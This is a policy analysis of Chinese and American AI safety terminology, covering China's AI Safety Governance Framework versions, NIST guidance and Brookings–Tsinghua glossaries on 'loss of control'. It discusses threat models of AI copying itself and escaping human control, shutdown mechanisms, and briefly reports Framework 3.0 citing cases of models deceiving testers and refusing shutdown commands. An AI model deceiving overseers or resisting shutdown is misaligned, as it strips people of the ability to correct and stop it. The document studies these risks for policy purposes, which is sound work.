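Xinhua, the state news agency, published at least two English versions: *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), dated 27 April, and *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), dated 29 April. CSET independently translated the Chinese, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

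| Version | On AI's basic hardware and software | On AI's risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout | 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*) | 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*) |
| Xinhua, 27 April | "independent, controllable" | "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| Xinhua, 29 April | "autonomous, controllable" | "safety, reliability and controllability" |
| CSET translation of Xinhua | "autonomously controllable" | "safety, reliability, and controllability" |

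The sentences around *zizhu kekong* show that Xi wants a foundation for AI that foreigners can't take away. Before using the phrase, he admits that China has gaps in basic theory and key technologies, and he calls for a concentrated effort to master high-end chips and basic software. In a note to its forum on the session, DigiChina explained that *zizhu* clearly means independence from "problematic foreign dependencies or interference". Paul Triolo, writing in the same forum, connected Xi's instruction with American technology controls and with what he called an existential Chinese fear of falling behind.

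In the later paragraph, Xi discusses AI itself rather than foreign suppliers. He calls its risks unprecedented and wants laws, ethical guidelines and warning systems to keep it safe, reliable and controllable.

A reader of the English translation could easily miss the change of subject. In Chinese, *zizhu kekong* is a single four-character expression. Xinhua's translators split it into two adjectives separated by a comma, so "controllable" looks like a separate quality, the same one that Xi asks for later.

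"Autonomous" adds to the confusion, because AI specialists use it for machines that act with little human supervision. An "autonomous, controllable" AI system sounds like a machine that acts on its own but remains under human control, when Xi meant a national industry that no foreign government could shut down. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* translated the expression as "self-controlled", which could suggest a machine in charge of itself, but immediately explained that Xi was calling for independence from foreign suppliers. "Independent", in the 27 April version, is the better of the two official choices, although readers must still work out what the system is independent of.

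Foreign readers could also give fair but different accounts of Xi's speech, depending on which paragraph interested them. Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) led with the technology contest. In the DigiChina forum, Scott Singer thought the passage on risks stood out, and called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date.

### Controllable by operators or by the state

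Even in the paragraph on risks, it is unclear who is supposed to be in control. An engineer makes a model controllable by changing how it behaves or by building a way to stop it, but Xi's list consists mostly of government actions. The list would equally suit a state that wants companies to keep their models under control and one that wants to supervise the whole technology itself.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, noted in the DigiChina forum that Xi did not name a specific technology or danger. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the most advanced risks. They also traced "safe, reliable and controllable" back to the Politburo's previous AI session in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so the party's leaders can't have coined the phrase in response to today's chatbots.

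Other officials and experts have used the term in different senses. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used it in an April 2025 essay on national security. *AI Safety in China #20* reported on the essay and took this as a sign of concern about machines escaping control. But in the same paragraph, Chen accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking those trying to catch up, and warned that AI could change the global balance of power and the way societies are governed. Given these concerns, he probably wants more than the ability to shut AI systems down.

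Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave the phrase a meaning much closer to Western usage. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that Hong's commentary on Framework 2.0 linked it to preventing runaway risks that could threaten human survival and to keeping AI firmly under human control. This is the clearest Chinese explanation of the phrase as meaning that machines obey people, but one professor's commentary isn't binding.

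State supervision is easier to find in practice than in definitions. *AI Safety in China #20* summarised the safety methods that Alibaba described in April 2025. The company keeps a library of approved answers to common questions. When no approved answer exists, it screens the user's question and the model's output for content that breaks the rules. The newsletter concluded that Alibaba focused on complying with Chinese regulations and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

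The party also sees AI as a tool for supervising other things. In the introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, from November 2025, CSET observed that Xi seemed to regard AI more as a help than as a threat to the party's control of the Chinese internet. These examples show more about what the state wants from AI than about how officials define *kekong*. The bank rules are better evidence that the word can include supervision, because the regulator cited *anquan kekong* when it asked for source code.

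### The nearest American phrases

No American phrase covers all three meanings. The one that looks closest is "safe, secure and trustworthy", from the title of Biden's 2023 executive order and later of a UN resolution, which also has three adjectives and starts with "safe", but "secure" and "trustworthy" don't include control. The order provided for some supervision by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, but an American reader would put that under "safe" or "secure". Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the phrase lost its main official support in Washington.

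"Trustworthy AI" on its own is closer to *kekao*, "reliable", than to *kekong*. Brookings (2024), in the American half of its glossary with Tsinghua, explains trust as aligning AI systems with a society's core values and minimising harm. It also says that trustworthiness still lacks a testable definition and that a user's decision to trust a system is psychological. Brookings lists transparency and explainability under the same heading. Both help with control by letting operators see what needs correcting, but they don't give operators the power to intervene.

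The reference to core values could also mean very different things in the two countries. A Chinese regulator could use almost the same sentence to justify testing chatbots against core socialist values.

Chinese experts seem comfortable with "trustworthy". Hong called trustworthy AI a "consensus concept". According to Jiang, Framework 2.0 has an addendum of principles for trustworthy AI that includes ultimate human control, which the American explanation leaves implicit.

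"Governability" is the best American match for a machine that obeys its operators. The word comes from the Defense Department's ethical principles for its own AI. In the version Brookings quotes, it means designing systems that do what they are meant to do, while people keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An engineer can test whether a system meets this definition, but the word sounds as if it were about government. A Chinese translator who didn't know the American definition could reasonably take "governable AI" to mean AI that the authorities can regulate, which is the supervision meaning of *kekong*.

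Brookings also defines "AI controllability" as "the ability to understand, regulate, and manage an AI system's decisionmaking process and output." It doesn't say whose ability this is. The definition could cover both an engineer's shutdown procedure and a censor's keyword filter, so the American experts reproduced much of the ambiguity of the Chinese word. Their definitions are unofficial, and the experts said official policy would supersede them.

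None of these phrases expresses *zizhu kekong*. Americans have similar worries. CAISI, for example, has instructions to look for back doors in adversaries' AI systems. But Americans discuss these worries as supply chain security or foreign influence, and they would not usually call a domestically made chip "controllable".

### Does "safe, reliable and controllable" escape the trade dispute?

In Chinese, the wording mostly shows which meaning of "controllable" is intended. The bank regulator used *anquan kekong* as a single label for products that a bank could buy. Xi's *anquan, kekao, kekong* lists three qualities that AI should have, and it doesn't include *zizhu* or mention procurement. Chinese officials normally use a different, standard expression to talk about replacing foreign chips, as Xi did in the same speech.

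The phrases are harder to tell apart in English. DigiChina translated the 2018 version as "secure, reliable, and controllable", which differs by only one word from the phrase in USTR's complaints. Using "safe" instead of "secure" does not help much, because USTR's 2015 fact sheet used "safe and controllable" in translating the title of the bank guidelines.

"Safe, reliable and controllable" is an established official term in China but not in the United States, where the closest official wording, on governability, covers only the Defense Department's systems. Both countries' ideas of control include operators being able to stop a system that behaves in unintended ways. They differ on state supervision, since an American company that agreed to "controllable" AI would not expect to submit its chatbot's political answers for approval.

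The phrase also does poorly on the test of advantage. American trade officials have a decade of reasons to hear it as a demand for source code or a preference for Chinese suppliers. Chinese officials would resist any agreement that seemed to make them give up *zizhu kekong*, because American export controls are a large part of why they want it. Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 put openness, open source and sharing first, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). That may reassure other countries, but American chipmakers can't learn from it whether they can sell to Chinese banks.

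Negotiators could avoid most of the problem by specifying who must have control and what they must be able to do. The requirement "Operators must be able to monitor the system and shut it down" does not cover where the system's chips came from or which opinions it may express. The Chinese version could still use *kekong*, as long as negotiators stated in the same sentence that the operators were in control.

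## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025

The AI Safety Governance Framework (*rengong zhineng anquan zhili kuangjia*, 人工智能安全治理框架) is a good starting point for officials who want to know which dangers Chinese regulators have in mind and what they expect of AI companies. In it, TC260 lists the risks of AI and matches them with technical measures for engineers and policies for government and industry. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024.

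The word *anquan* in the framework's title has again been translated in two ways. TC260's English version uses "Safety", while *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a note for the law firm Haynes Boone, uses "Security". The framework also uses the word in its political sense, listing "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content could threaten.

### Authors and legal force

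The Cyberspace Administration oversaw the drafting. TC260 gathered contributions to 1.0 from across the Chinese AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The main organiser for 2.0 was CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency centre, which is also under the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan and Singer found that the contributors included many of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing, as well as major laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

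Because the Framework had so many contributors, it is good evidence of what Chinese regulators and engineers can agree to write down, but weaker evidence of what the party's leaders care about most. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect the addition of newer dangers to the list to change that.

The Cyberspace Administration announced version 2.0 as a "technical document" of TC260, a category that ranks below national standards, most of which are themselves only recommendations. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the Framework is meant to lead to national standards, then to detailed rules for each industry, and finally to the way each company grades its own systems. A recommendation becomes mandatory only if a regulator requires it at one of these stages.

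This arrangement may suit the Cyberspace Administration. Geopolitechs observes that the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and argues that it keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Guidance is quicker to revise than a regulation, and mistakes in it do less harm.

### How the 2024 version works

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) begins with four principles: be inclusive and prudent, identify risks and respond quickly, combine technology with management, and cooperate internationally. The framework introduces these principles with a list of commitments. The first commitment includes the set phrase "equal emphasis on development and security", and the second is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". A company could read these commitments as permission to go ahead.

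The AI Safety Governance Framework describes 26 risks. Thirteen are "inherent" to the technology and come from models, data or computing systems. They include biased training data, opaque reasoning, stolen model parameters and hidden back doors. The other thirteen arise when people use AI, and the framework sorts them into risks to cyberspace, the real world, human cognition and ethics. They include cyberattacks, weapons, "cognitive warfare" and widening social inequality.

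In a closing table, TC260 matched each risk with one or more technical countermeasures, and each group of risks with broader governance measures such as better data protection rules or research on explainability. It prescribed more explainable systems and secure development standards for hallucination, in which a model presents made-up information as fact. TC260 also gave 35 pieces of advice to developers, service providers, users in sensitive sectors and the general public.

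The framework's countermeasures are not always adequate for the risks they address. The last risk listed is that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. TC260 matched it with a single technical countermeasure, "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety. These measures would help if a hospital's diagnostic system failed, but they would not cover a model that had copied itself out of a company's laboratory.

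An American official could not endorse the list of inherent risks because of its entry on "supply chain security". There, the AI Safety Governance Framework warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". The United States is the obvious target, though it is not named. The framework thus groups American restrictions on chip sales with dangers such as data leaks and back doors. The same worry lies behind *zizhu kekong*, though the English text does not use any translation of that phrase here. Elsewhere, TC260 told Chinese developers to obey export controls when they provide models abroad.

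TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold. Biden's executive order based its reporting duty on computing power too, so until Trump revoked the order, the two governments were perhaps closer on this duty than on any other in TC260's document. However, the Chinese version was only a proposal and did not specify a numerical threshold.

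### What changed in 2025

TC260 kept the framework's structure in version 2.0 and added detail to every part, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Jiang reports that in the preface, the drafters attribute the update to AI progress "beyond expectation", especially in models that reason at length and small, capable models that anyone can download.

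| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four | Five; the addition is trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
| Types of risk | Inherent to the technology; arising from its use | The same two, plus "derivative" effects on society and the environment |
| Open-weight models | A way to make the supply chain more secure | Also a danger, because flaws spread and criminals can adapt the models |
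| Jobs | AI is changing "traditional views on employment" | AI is reducing demand for traditional labour |
| Weapons knowledge | AI helps non-experts to make and use weapons | Explains how, through training data and search tools |
| Runaway AI | Emergency controls in sensitive sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control and human final decision |
| Grading | Grade AI systems by features, functions and use | Five levels of risk, judged by three factors |
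| Practical advice | Arranged by who needs it | Arranged by stage, from research to everyday use |

The change on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was the most awkward for China. In version 1.0, TC260 had recommended open-source AI as protection against supply disruptions, and Chinese companies then became the leading publishers of open-weight models. Version 2.0 warned that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. Version 2.0 called for stronger assessment of flaws that spread this way, a remedy they found unsatisfying. A stricter one would have hurt an industry that the government supports.

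Framework 1.0 referred vaguely to changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. A year later, Framework 2.0 stated directly that labour was losing value relative to capital, technology and data. It listed this among the new "derivative" risks, along with AI's use of electricity, land and water and users' emotional dependence on humanlike products. The framework treats all of these as matters of AI *anquan*, while American officials would usually discuss them as economic, environmental or consumer questions.

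The fifth principle is *kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong* (可信应用、防范失控), "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the update a "major leap" because its main aim had become keeping the technology under human control. Wang exaggerates somewhat, because Framework 1.0 had already listed AI seizing control as the last of its risks and included keeping AI under human authority in its advice to users in sensitive sectors. Framework 2.0 made the idea a principle and added countermeasures specifically for it.

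Sheehan and Singer quote two of these, "circuit breakers and one-click control", which TC260 recommends for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it with one command. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, the drafters added that a human control system at critical stages should leave people with the final decision. The effect of this provision depends largely on which stages count as critical, which might include approving a large loan at a bank or starting a training run at an AI laboratory.

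The grading system is meant to help with such questions. An assessor considers how intelligent an AI system is, what it is used for and how widely, then assigns one of five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The same model would presumably get a higher grade for managing a power grid than for recommending films. American AI companies mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do, which resembles only the first factor. On the Chinese scale, a fairly weak system could still be a serious risk if enough people depended on it. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", with the details left to each industry's regulators.

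### Weapons knowledge in Chinese and American guidance

Neither government wants AI to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, so this risk is a good test of shared vocabulary. TC260's Framework 1.0 lists it among the real-world risks, as "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

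The closing table matches this entry with two countermeasures. Providers should restrict their services to a preset scope and cut features that people might abuse, and they should get better at tracing what customers use AI for. The governance measures, which include grading, traceability and international cooperation, are the same as for every other risk of use. A third relevant countermeasure, listed under data, is that developers should exclude sensitive material on these weapons from training data. TC260 matched that one with improper content and data leaks rather than with weapons.

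Framework 2.0 explains the danger better than the first version. It notes that models learn from very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while answering. It classifies this risk as loss of control (*shikong*) over the knowledge itself. It again proposes removing sensitive training data, but that does not prevent a model from finding the same material with a search tool.

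The nearest American texts come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Sheehan and Singer note that it is voluntary, like TC260's Framework. NIST organised it around four activities (govern, map, measure and manage), which each company applies to the risks it finds in its own systems. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that names twelve risks. The first is "CBRN information or capabilities", which refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

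| Step | China: Framework 1.0 | United States: NIST's generative AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| Name the danger | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Choose training data | Exclude sensitive material on these weapons | Set data policies that take the danger into account |
| Test the model | Test safety regularly; no test for weapons knowledge specified | Plan periodic tests for this capability before developing a highly capable model |
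| Decide on release | Restrict the service and cut features open to abuse | Set minimum criteria for a "go" or "no-go" decision |
| Respond afterwards | Trace end use; report safety incidents to the authorities | Monitor the system; report incidents where the law already requires it |

TC260 and NIST list almost the same weapons, except that TC260 includes missiles and NIST includes radiological weapons. Their advice to companies differs more. A company that followed NIST's advice would measure how much its model knows about weapons and might decide not to release the model, while one that followed TC260's would try to keep that knowledge out of the model and then monitor its customers. Both could truthfully say that they manage the risk of AI-assisted weapons, but only the company following NIST's advice would necessarily have a test result to share.

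The Chinese measures also work poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A provider cannot remove features or trace end use once the model is running on someone else's computer. Excluding dangerous training data still helps, but a determined user can train the model further on the missing data. NIST's tests come before release, when the developer can still withhold the model. This makes them more useful than the Chinese measures for open-weight models, and Chinese companies need them most.

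Chinese and American guidance match more closely on stopping a system. NIST recommends that companies have ways to override, disengage or deactivate AI whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use, and make clear who is responsible for doing so. The same switch could satisfy both this recommendation and the Chinese request for one-click control. NIST's condition for using it is broader than the Chinese one, because a system can depart from its intended use well before the situation becomes extreme.

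NIST's guidance may not represent American policy for long. In July 2025, the US AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. This would reduce the overlap with the Chinese framework, which lists false content, discrimination and energy use as safety risks, but would not affect the overlap on weapons.

### A plan for Chinese regulators or a message to foreigners?

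Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that TC260 wrote the Framework mainly for a domestic audience. They saw it as a plan for future technical standards and an example that China could offer to other countries, but not as the groundwork for an international agreement. If they are right, the Framework's warnings about runaway AI may indicate which duties Chinese regulators and companies will face next. An American reader should discount those warnings if TC260 instead wrote the Framework mainly for diplomatic purposes.

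They gave two main reasons for thinking the framework was more than publicity. First, TC260 had begun turning the first version into Chinese standards within months, which would be a lot of work for a publicity document. Second, the Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. China took a different proposal, on international cooperation in applying AI, to the UN General Assembly a week later.

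There is also evidence that the framework was aimed at foreign readers, some of it from Sheehan and Singer themselves. TC260 issued official English translations of both versions, and stated that the first was meant to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments. A CNCERT-CC official said that 2.0 would help build governance "that transcends borders, sectors, and industries", in Geopolitechs' translation. A state newspaper covered 2.0 in English under the headline "AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management" (Lin, 2025). According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing, whose commentary on 2.0 linked controllability to human survival, told Chinese readers that 2.0's rules on labelling AI content were in line with American and European approaches.

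The diplomatic use has grown since Sheehan and Singer wrote. In September 2026, when reporters asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about warnings from American AI researchers, he cited the previous day's release of version 3.0 as part of China's response to such risks, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A week later, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published a brief on what the new version "tells us before Xi meets Trump".

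All three versions of the framework came out during cybersecurity week, on 9, 15 and 14 September respectively, so version 3.0 probably appeared shortly before the Washington summit because of the annual schedule. Version 2.0 may likewise have been released at a domestic event only because version 1.0 had been the year before.

Sheehan and Singer are probably right that the drafters were writing for a domestic audience. A Chinese diplomat can quote a plan to foreigners even if it was written for readers in China, and translating it takes little effort. How regulators have used the plan is better evidence of its intended audience.

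### The standards that followed

TC260 began with a draft plan in January 2025 for the standards needed to put Framework 1.0 into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* noted that plans for technical standards in that period also covered frontier risks, the dangers of the most advanced models.

Labelling of AI-generated content is the best example of a Framework recommendation that became mandatory. In version 1.0, TC260 called for explicit labels, which users can see, and implicit ones, which developers embed in a file's data. A mandatory national standard requiring both took effect on 1 September 2025, together with rules from the Cyberspace Administration. The Framework may not have caused this change, because the regulator had already required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023.

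Other measures are weaker or narrower:

- **Emergency response.** A week after 2.0 appeared, TC260 published guidelines for classifying AI incidents into four levels of severity and responding to them. According to AI Safety in China, they cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, with no reference to loss of control. They are guidelines, not regulations.
- **Risk grading.** TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard ten days after releasing 2.0.
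- **The Cybersecurity Law.** In October 2025 China added an article on AI that promises better ethics guidelines and closer monitoring of risks. It is binding law but puts no new duties on developers.
- **Incident reporting.** Since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators four, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties*. These deadlines are binding, but they apply to cybersecurity in general.

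The content-control standard for chatbots took effect on the same day as the reporting deadlines. Regulators have therefore moved fastest on labels, forbidden content and ordinary cyber incidents, all of which they were already regulating before 2024. None of these measures requires a company to test for weapons knowledge, install a circuit breaker or register a powerful model.

This order may reflect the perceived likelihood of each risk as much as politics. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control over human-level AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it considered this unlikely in the near term. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. So far that is true of labelling, but American officials can't yet assume it will be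 true of the dangers they would most want to discuss.

### Version 3.0

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee again worked under the Cyberspace Administration, this time with bodies that included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies. The framework still classifies risks, then sets out technical responses and governance measures. Xinhua describes its guiding principle as strengthening awareness of risk and ensuring *anquan kekong*. The banking regulator used that phrase about procurement in 2014, and the framework applies it to AI risks.

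The main addition covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves and can operate other software. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) put them in its headline. OhmyNews reports that TC260 listed agents and robots separately among the risks of use, and discussed real cases in which models had deceived their testers or refused commands to shut down. In an appendix, TC260 recommended giving every agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk operations, and cancelling an agent's credentials when it is retired. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, authorises and dismisses staff.

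These recommendations are more specific about control than the passages quoted from the earlier versions, although someone still has to decide which operations are high-risk. An American security engineer would recognise most of the appendix as normal practice.

Much of the political content has stayed. OhmyNews found that the drafters still listed foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk, along with cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security. Its conclusion that Americans fear technology escaping from people, while China fears it escaping from the order of state and society, is too simple. Chinese drafters have warned about AI seizing control since 2024, and NIST's twelve risks include invented facts, harmful bias, environmental damage and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. The items with no American counterpart are mostly about ideology and foreign pressure.

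The Chinese definition of "trustworthy" now also covers foreign pressure. According to OhmyNews, TC260's principles for trustworthy AI in 3.0 include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A year earlier, Hong had called trustworthy AI a "consensus concept". An American diplomat trying to persuade other countries not to buy Chinese AI would take the new principle as criticism of that work and could not sign a text that adopted it.

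## Parallel glossaries and the definition of "loss of control"

TC260 made preventing loss of control, or *shikong* (失控), a principle of Framework 2.0, but Chinese specialists had not settled what the term means for an AI system. American specialists had to write their own definition too. The definitions are easiest to compare in a pair of glossaries, one American and one Chinese, from the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS.

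### How the teams write the glossaries

The two teams exchange lists of terms and discuss them, but each writes its own definitions and publishes them under its own name. For official sources, the American team quoted the Pentagon's dictionary and NIST, while the Chinese team used the People's Liberation Army's dictionary of military terms, national standards and an official Chinese paper on autonomous weapons.

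The original plan sounded more like a joint text. In April 2024 Tsinghua CISS described the aim as a comprehensive manual of AI terms and concepts. The Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 terms had reached "joint interpretation". This probably meant only that the teams had explained the terms to each other, because the definitions they later published differ.

Brookings published the first American glossary on 30 August 2024. Its Chinese counterpart, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 entries, mostly on weapons, military command and the technology itself. Two of the Chinese working group's fourteen members were professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology.

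The teams turned to risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that they discussed more than 20 terms in a session led by Xiao Qian of CISS and Tucker Hamilton, who used to run AI testing for the US Air Force. Each team then defined nine of the terms. Brookings added its definitions on 15 March, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) followed a week later.

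On 20 January 2026 Brookings added one more term but did not name it. The term was almost certainly "loss of control", because Tsinghua CISS released a paper on it the same day.

Writing separately lets each team say when a term has no exact equivalent or isn't official. The Chinese experts offered "command relationship" as the nearest Chinese equivalent of "chain of command", and noted that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term. In a joint text, a translator would probably have supplied a Chinese phrase without readers noticing the gap.

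The participants described their work at a public event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who leads the American team, said the lack of shared definitions had kept the two sides from understanding each other precisely. Dong Ting of CISS recalled that everyone agreed on the need to manage AI risks but not on which risks they meant. Some of these risks turned out to be familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

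Dong sees the disagreements as part of the result. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), a China Daily article, quotes her as saying that the exercise is also about "understanding why we define things differently". The article nevertheless calls the two documents a "shared glossary" that provides a "common framework", which could easily lead readers to believe that the two teams had agreed on what the terms mean.

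### Two definitions of "loss of control"

Brookings defines loss of control as "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". It says possible causes include misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its designers didn't intend, and the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. These are the standard worries of Western AI safety research. Brookings cites a government source for many of its entries but not for this one, so the American experts apparently had no official definition to borrow either.

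The Chinese experts were open about the problem. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military law scholar Li Qiang, begins by stating that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI. Li therefore builds one in four steps:

1. Loss of control is the opposite of control, so any situation that falls short of control counts.
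2. Control means being in charge of something and keeping it within bounds. It requires the ability to evaluate the thing accurately and to correct its course.
3. Control can fail in two places. The machine may stop following rules or human wishes, or people may lose the ability to manage it.
4. An AI system is therefore out of control if it fails to operate in accordance with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

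The second half of Li's definition is very close to the American one. The first half makes his much broader, because the "or" between them means that a machine failing to follow human objectives counts as loss of control even if someone can switch it off.

| Event | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside servers and its developer can't shut it down | Loss of control | Loss of control |
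| A model deceives its testers, but engineers could still switch it off | Probably, because they can't oversee it | Loss of control |
| A warehouse robot takes a wrong turn and a worker stops it at once | No | Loss of control |
| A terrorist gets weapons advice from a model that follows every instruction | No | Loss of control, over weapons knowledge |

Li's text can fairly be read to cover the warehouse robot. He includes "behavioral loss of control", a category from a 2025 Chinese white paper on AI agents, for an agent that leaves its planned course with unpredictable physical consequences. The causes include a badly specified objective and poor resource management. A Western engineer might call some of these cases malfunctions.

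Li's definition could also cover political content. He lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs among the remedies for loss of control, to keep its content controllable, compliant and safe. A chatbot that expressed forbidden opinions would be out of control by the first half of his definition, because its developer intended it to follow the content rules, though Li doesn't say this himself.

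Li might have done better to start from the 2024 Chinese glossary, in which Tsinghua CISS equated "controllability" with "human control". Under that entry, people must be able to direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate an AI system. An inspector could check each of these abilities, and defining loss of control as the loss of one or more of them would exclude the robot that a worker can stop. Unlike the American entry on controllability, the Chinese entry also specifies that humans must have these abilities.

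Different expectations about the technology may explain some of the gap. At the January 2025 event, Ryan Hass of Brookings said the Chinese participants were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in general. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Dong said many Chinese researchers and companies concentrated on practical applications. Someone who expects mainly ordinary AI systems for years to come has reason to want a definition of "loss of control" that covers failures in those systems.

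But the difference is easy to exaggerate. Xiao told the same audience that Chinese scientists were fiercely divided over AGI, and the main example in Li's paper is an AI that suddenly becomes far more intelligent than anyone expected.

### Weapons knowledge that escapes control

Li took that example from Framework 2.0, where the AI goes on to copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, much as in Framework 1.0. The American definition also includes self-replication, but not self-awareness. An American safety researcher would say that a machine can become dangerous without being self-aware.

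The Chinese heading for this scenario is *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "breaking away from human control". TC260 uses *shikong* for the same kind of danger in the Framework's fifth principle, which calls for strictly preventing *shikong* risks that threaten humanity's survival and development.

TC260 also uses *shikong* in the heading of a very different entry, on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that entry, the term refers to losing control of knowledge and capabilities. The model may do exactly what its user asks, but the government loses the ability to limit who knows how to make these weapons.

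Li accepts both uses and lists the weapons entry directly under his general definition, although the entry doesn't fit that definition. A model that helps a terrorist can be operating as the terrorist intended, while he remains able to intervene. It is out of control only from the point of view of the authorities, or of a developer who wanted to prevent such use.

The Framework mixes the two uses again in its proposals for international cooperation. Under a heading about building consensus on *shikong* risks, TC260 first asks for tighter management of what people use AI for, with special requirements for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile applications. It asks developers only later to test regularly whether a model might itself get out of control. A Chinese official who proposes working together on "loss of control" could therefore be thinking mainly of terrorists, while an American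 counterpart is thinking of a machine that escapes its developers.

English is similarly loose. Brookings also defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". In one version, a fault in a military system starts a chain reaction that governments can't stop quickly, or at all. In another, governments no longer know which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, which could happen even if every machine worked as designed. But "loss of control" has become a narrower technical term in English-language AI safety, while *shikong* has kept its everyday range of meanings.

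This difference would matter a great deal if the two governments ever agreed to notify each other of "loss of control". China might expect to be notified when a criminal group used an American model to design a pathogen, while the United States might not think the agreement applied. A Chinese company might also have to report minor robot accidents that didn't interest American officials.

Longer phrases would solve most of this problem. "Operators can no longer monitor or stop an AI system" describes one danger, and "people are using AI to build weapons" describes the other. The Track 2 teams already treat the second danger as a separate subject. It was one of the main topics when Tsinghua CISS met Brookings in Munich in February 2026, according to the CISS report *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), which covers the misuse of AI by groups such as terrorists and criminals.

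### "Overall" and "effective" control

At the end of his paper, Li borrows two tests that international courts have used to decide when a state is responsible for the actions of an armed group it supports. The International Court of Justice required "effective control" in 1986, in a case about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred the looser test of "overall control" in 1999.

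Tsinghua CISS explains two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. The state has overall control if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Effective control requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. Li suggests applying both tests to AI by analogy, replacing "armed group" with "AI system".

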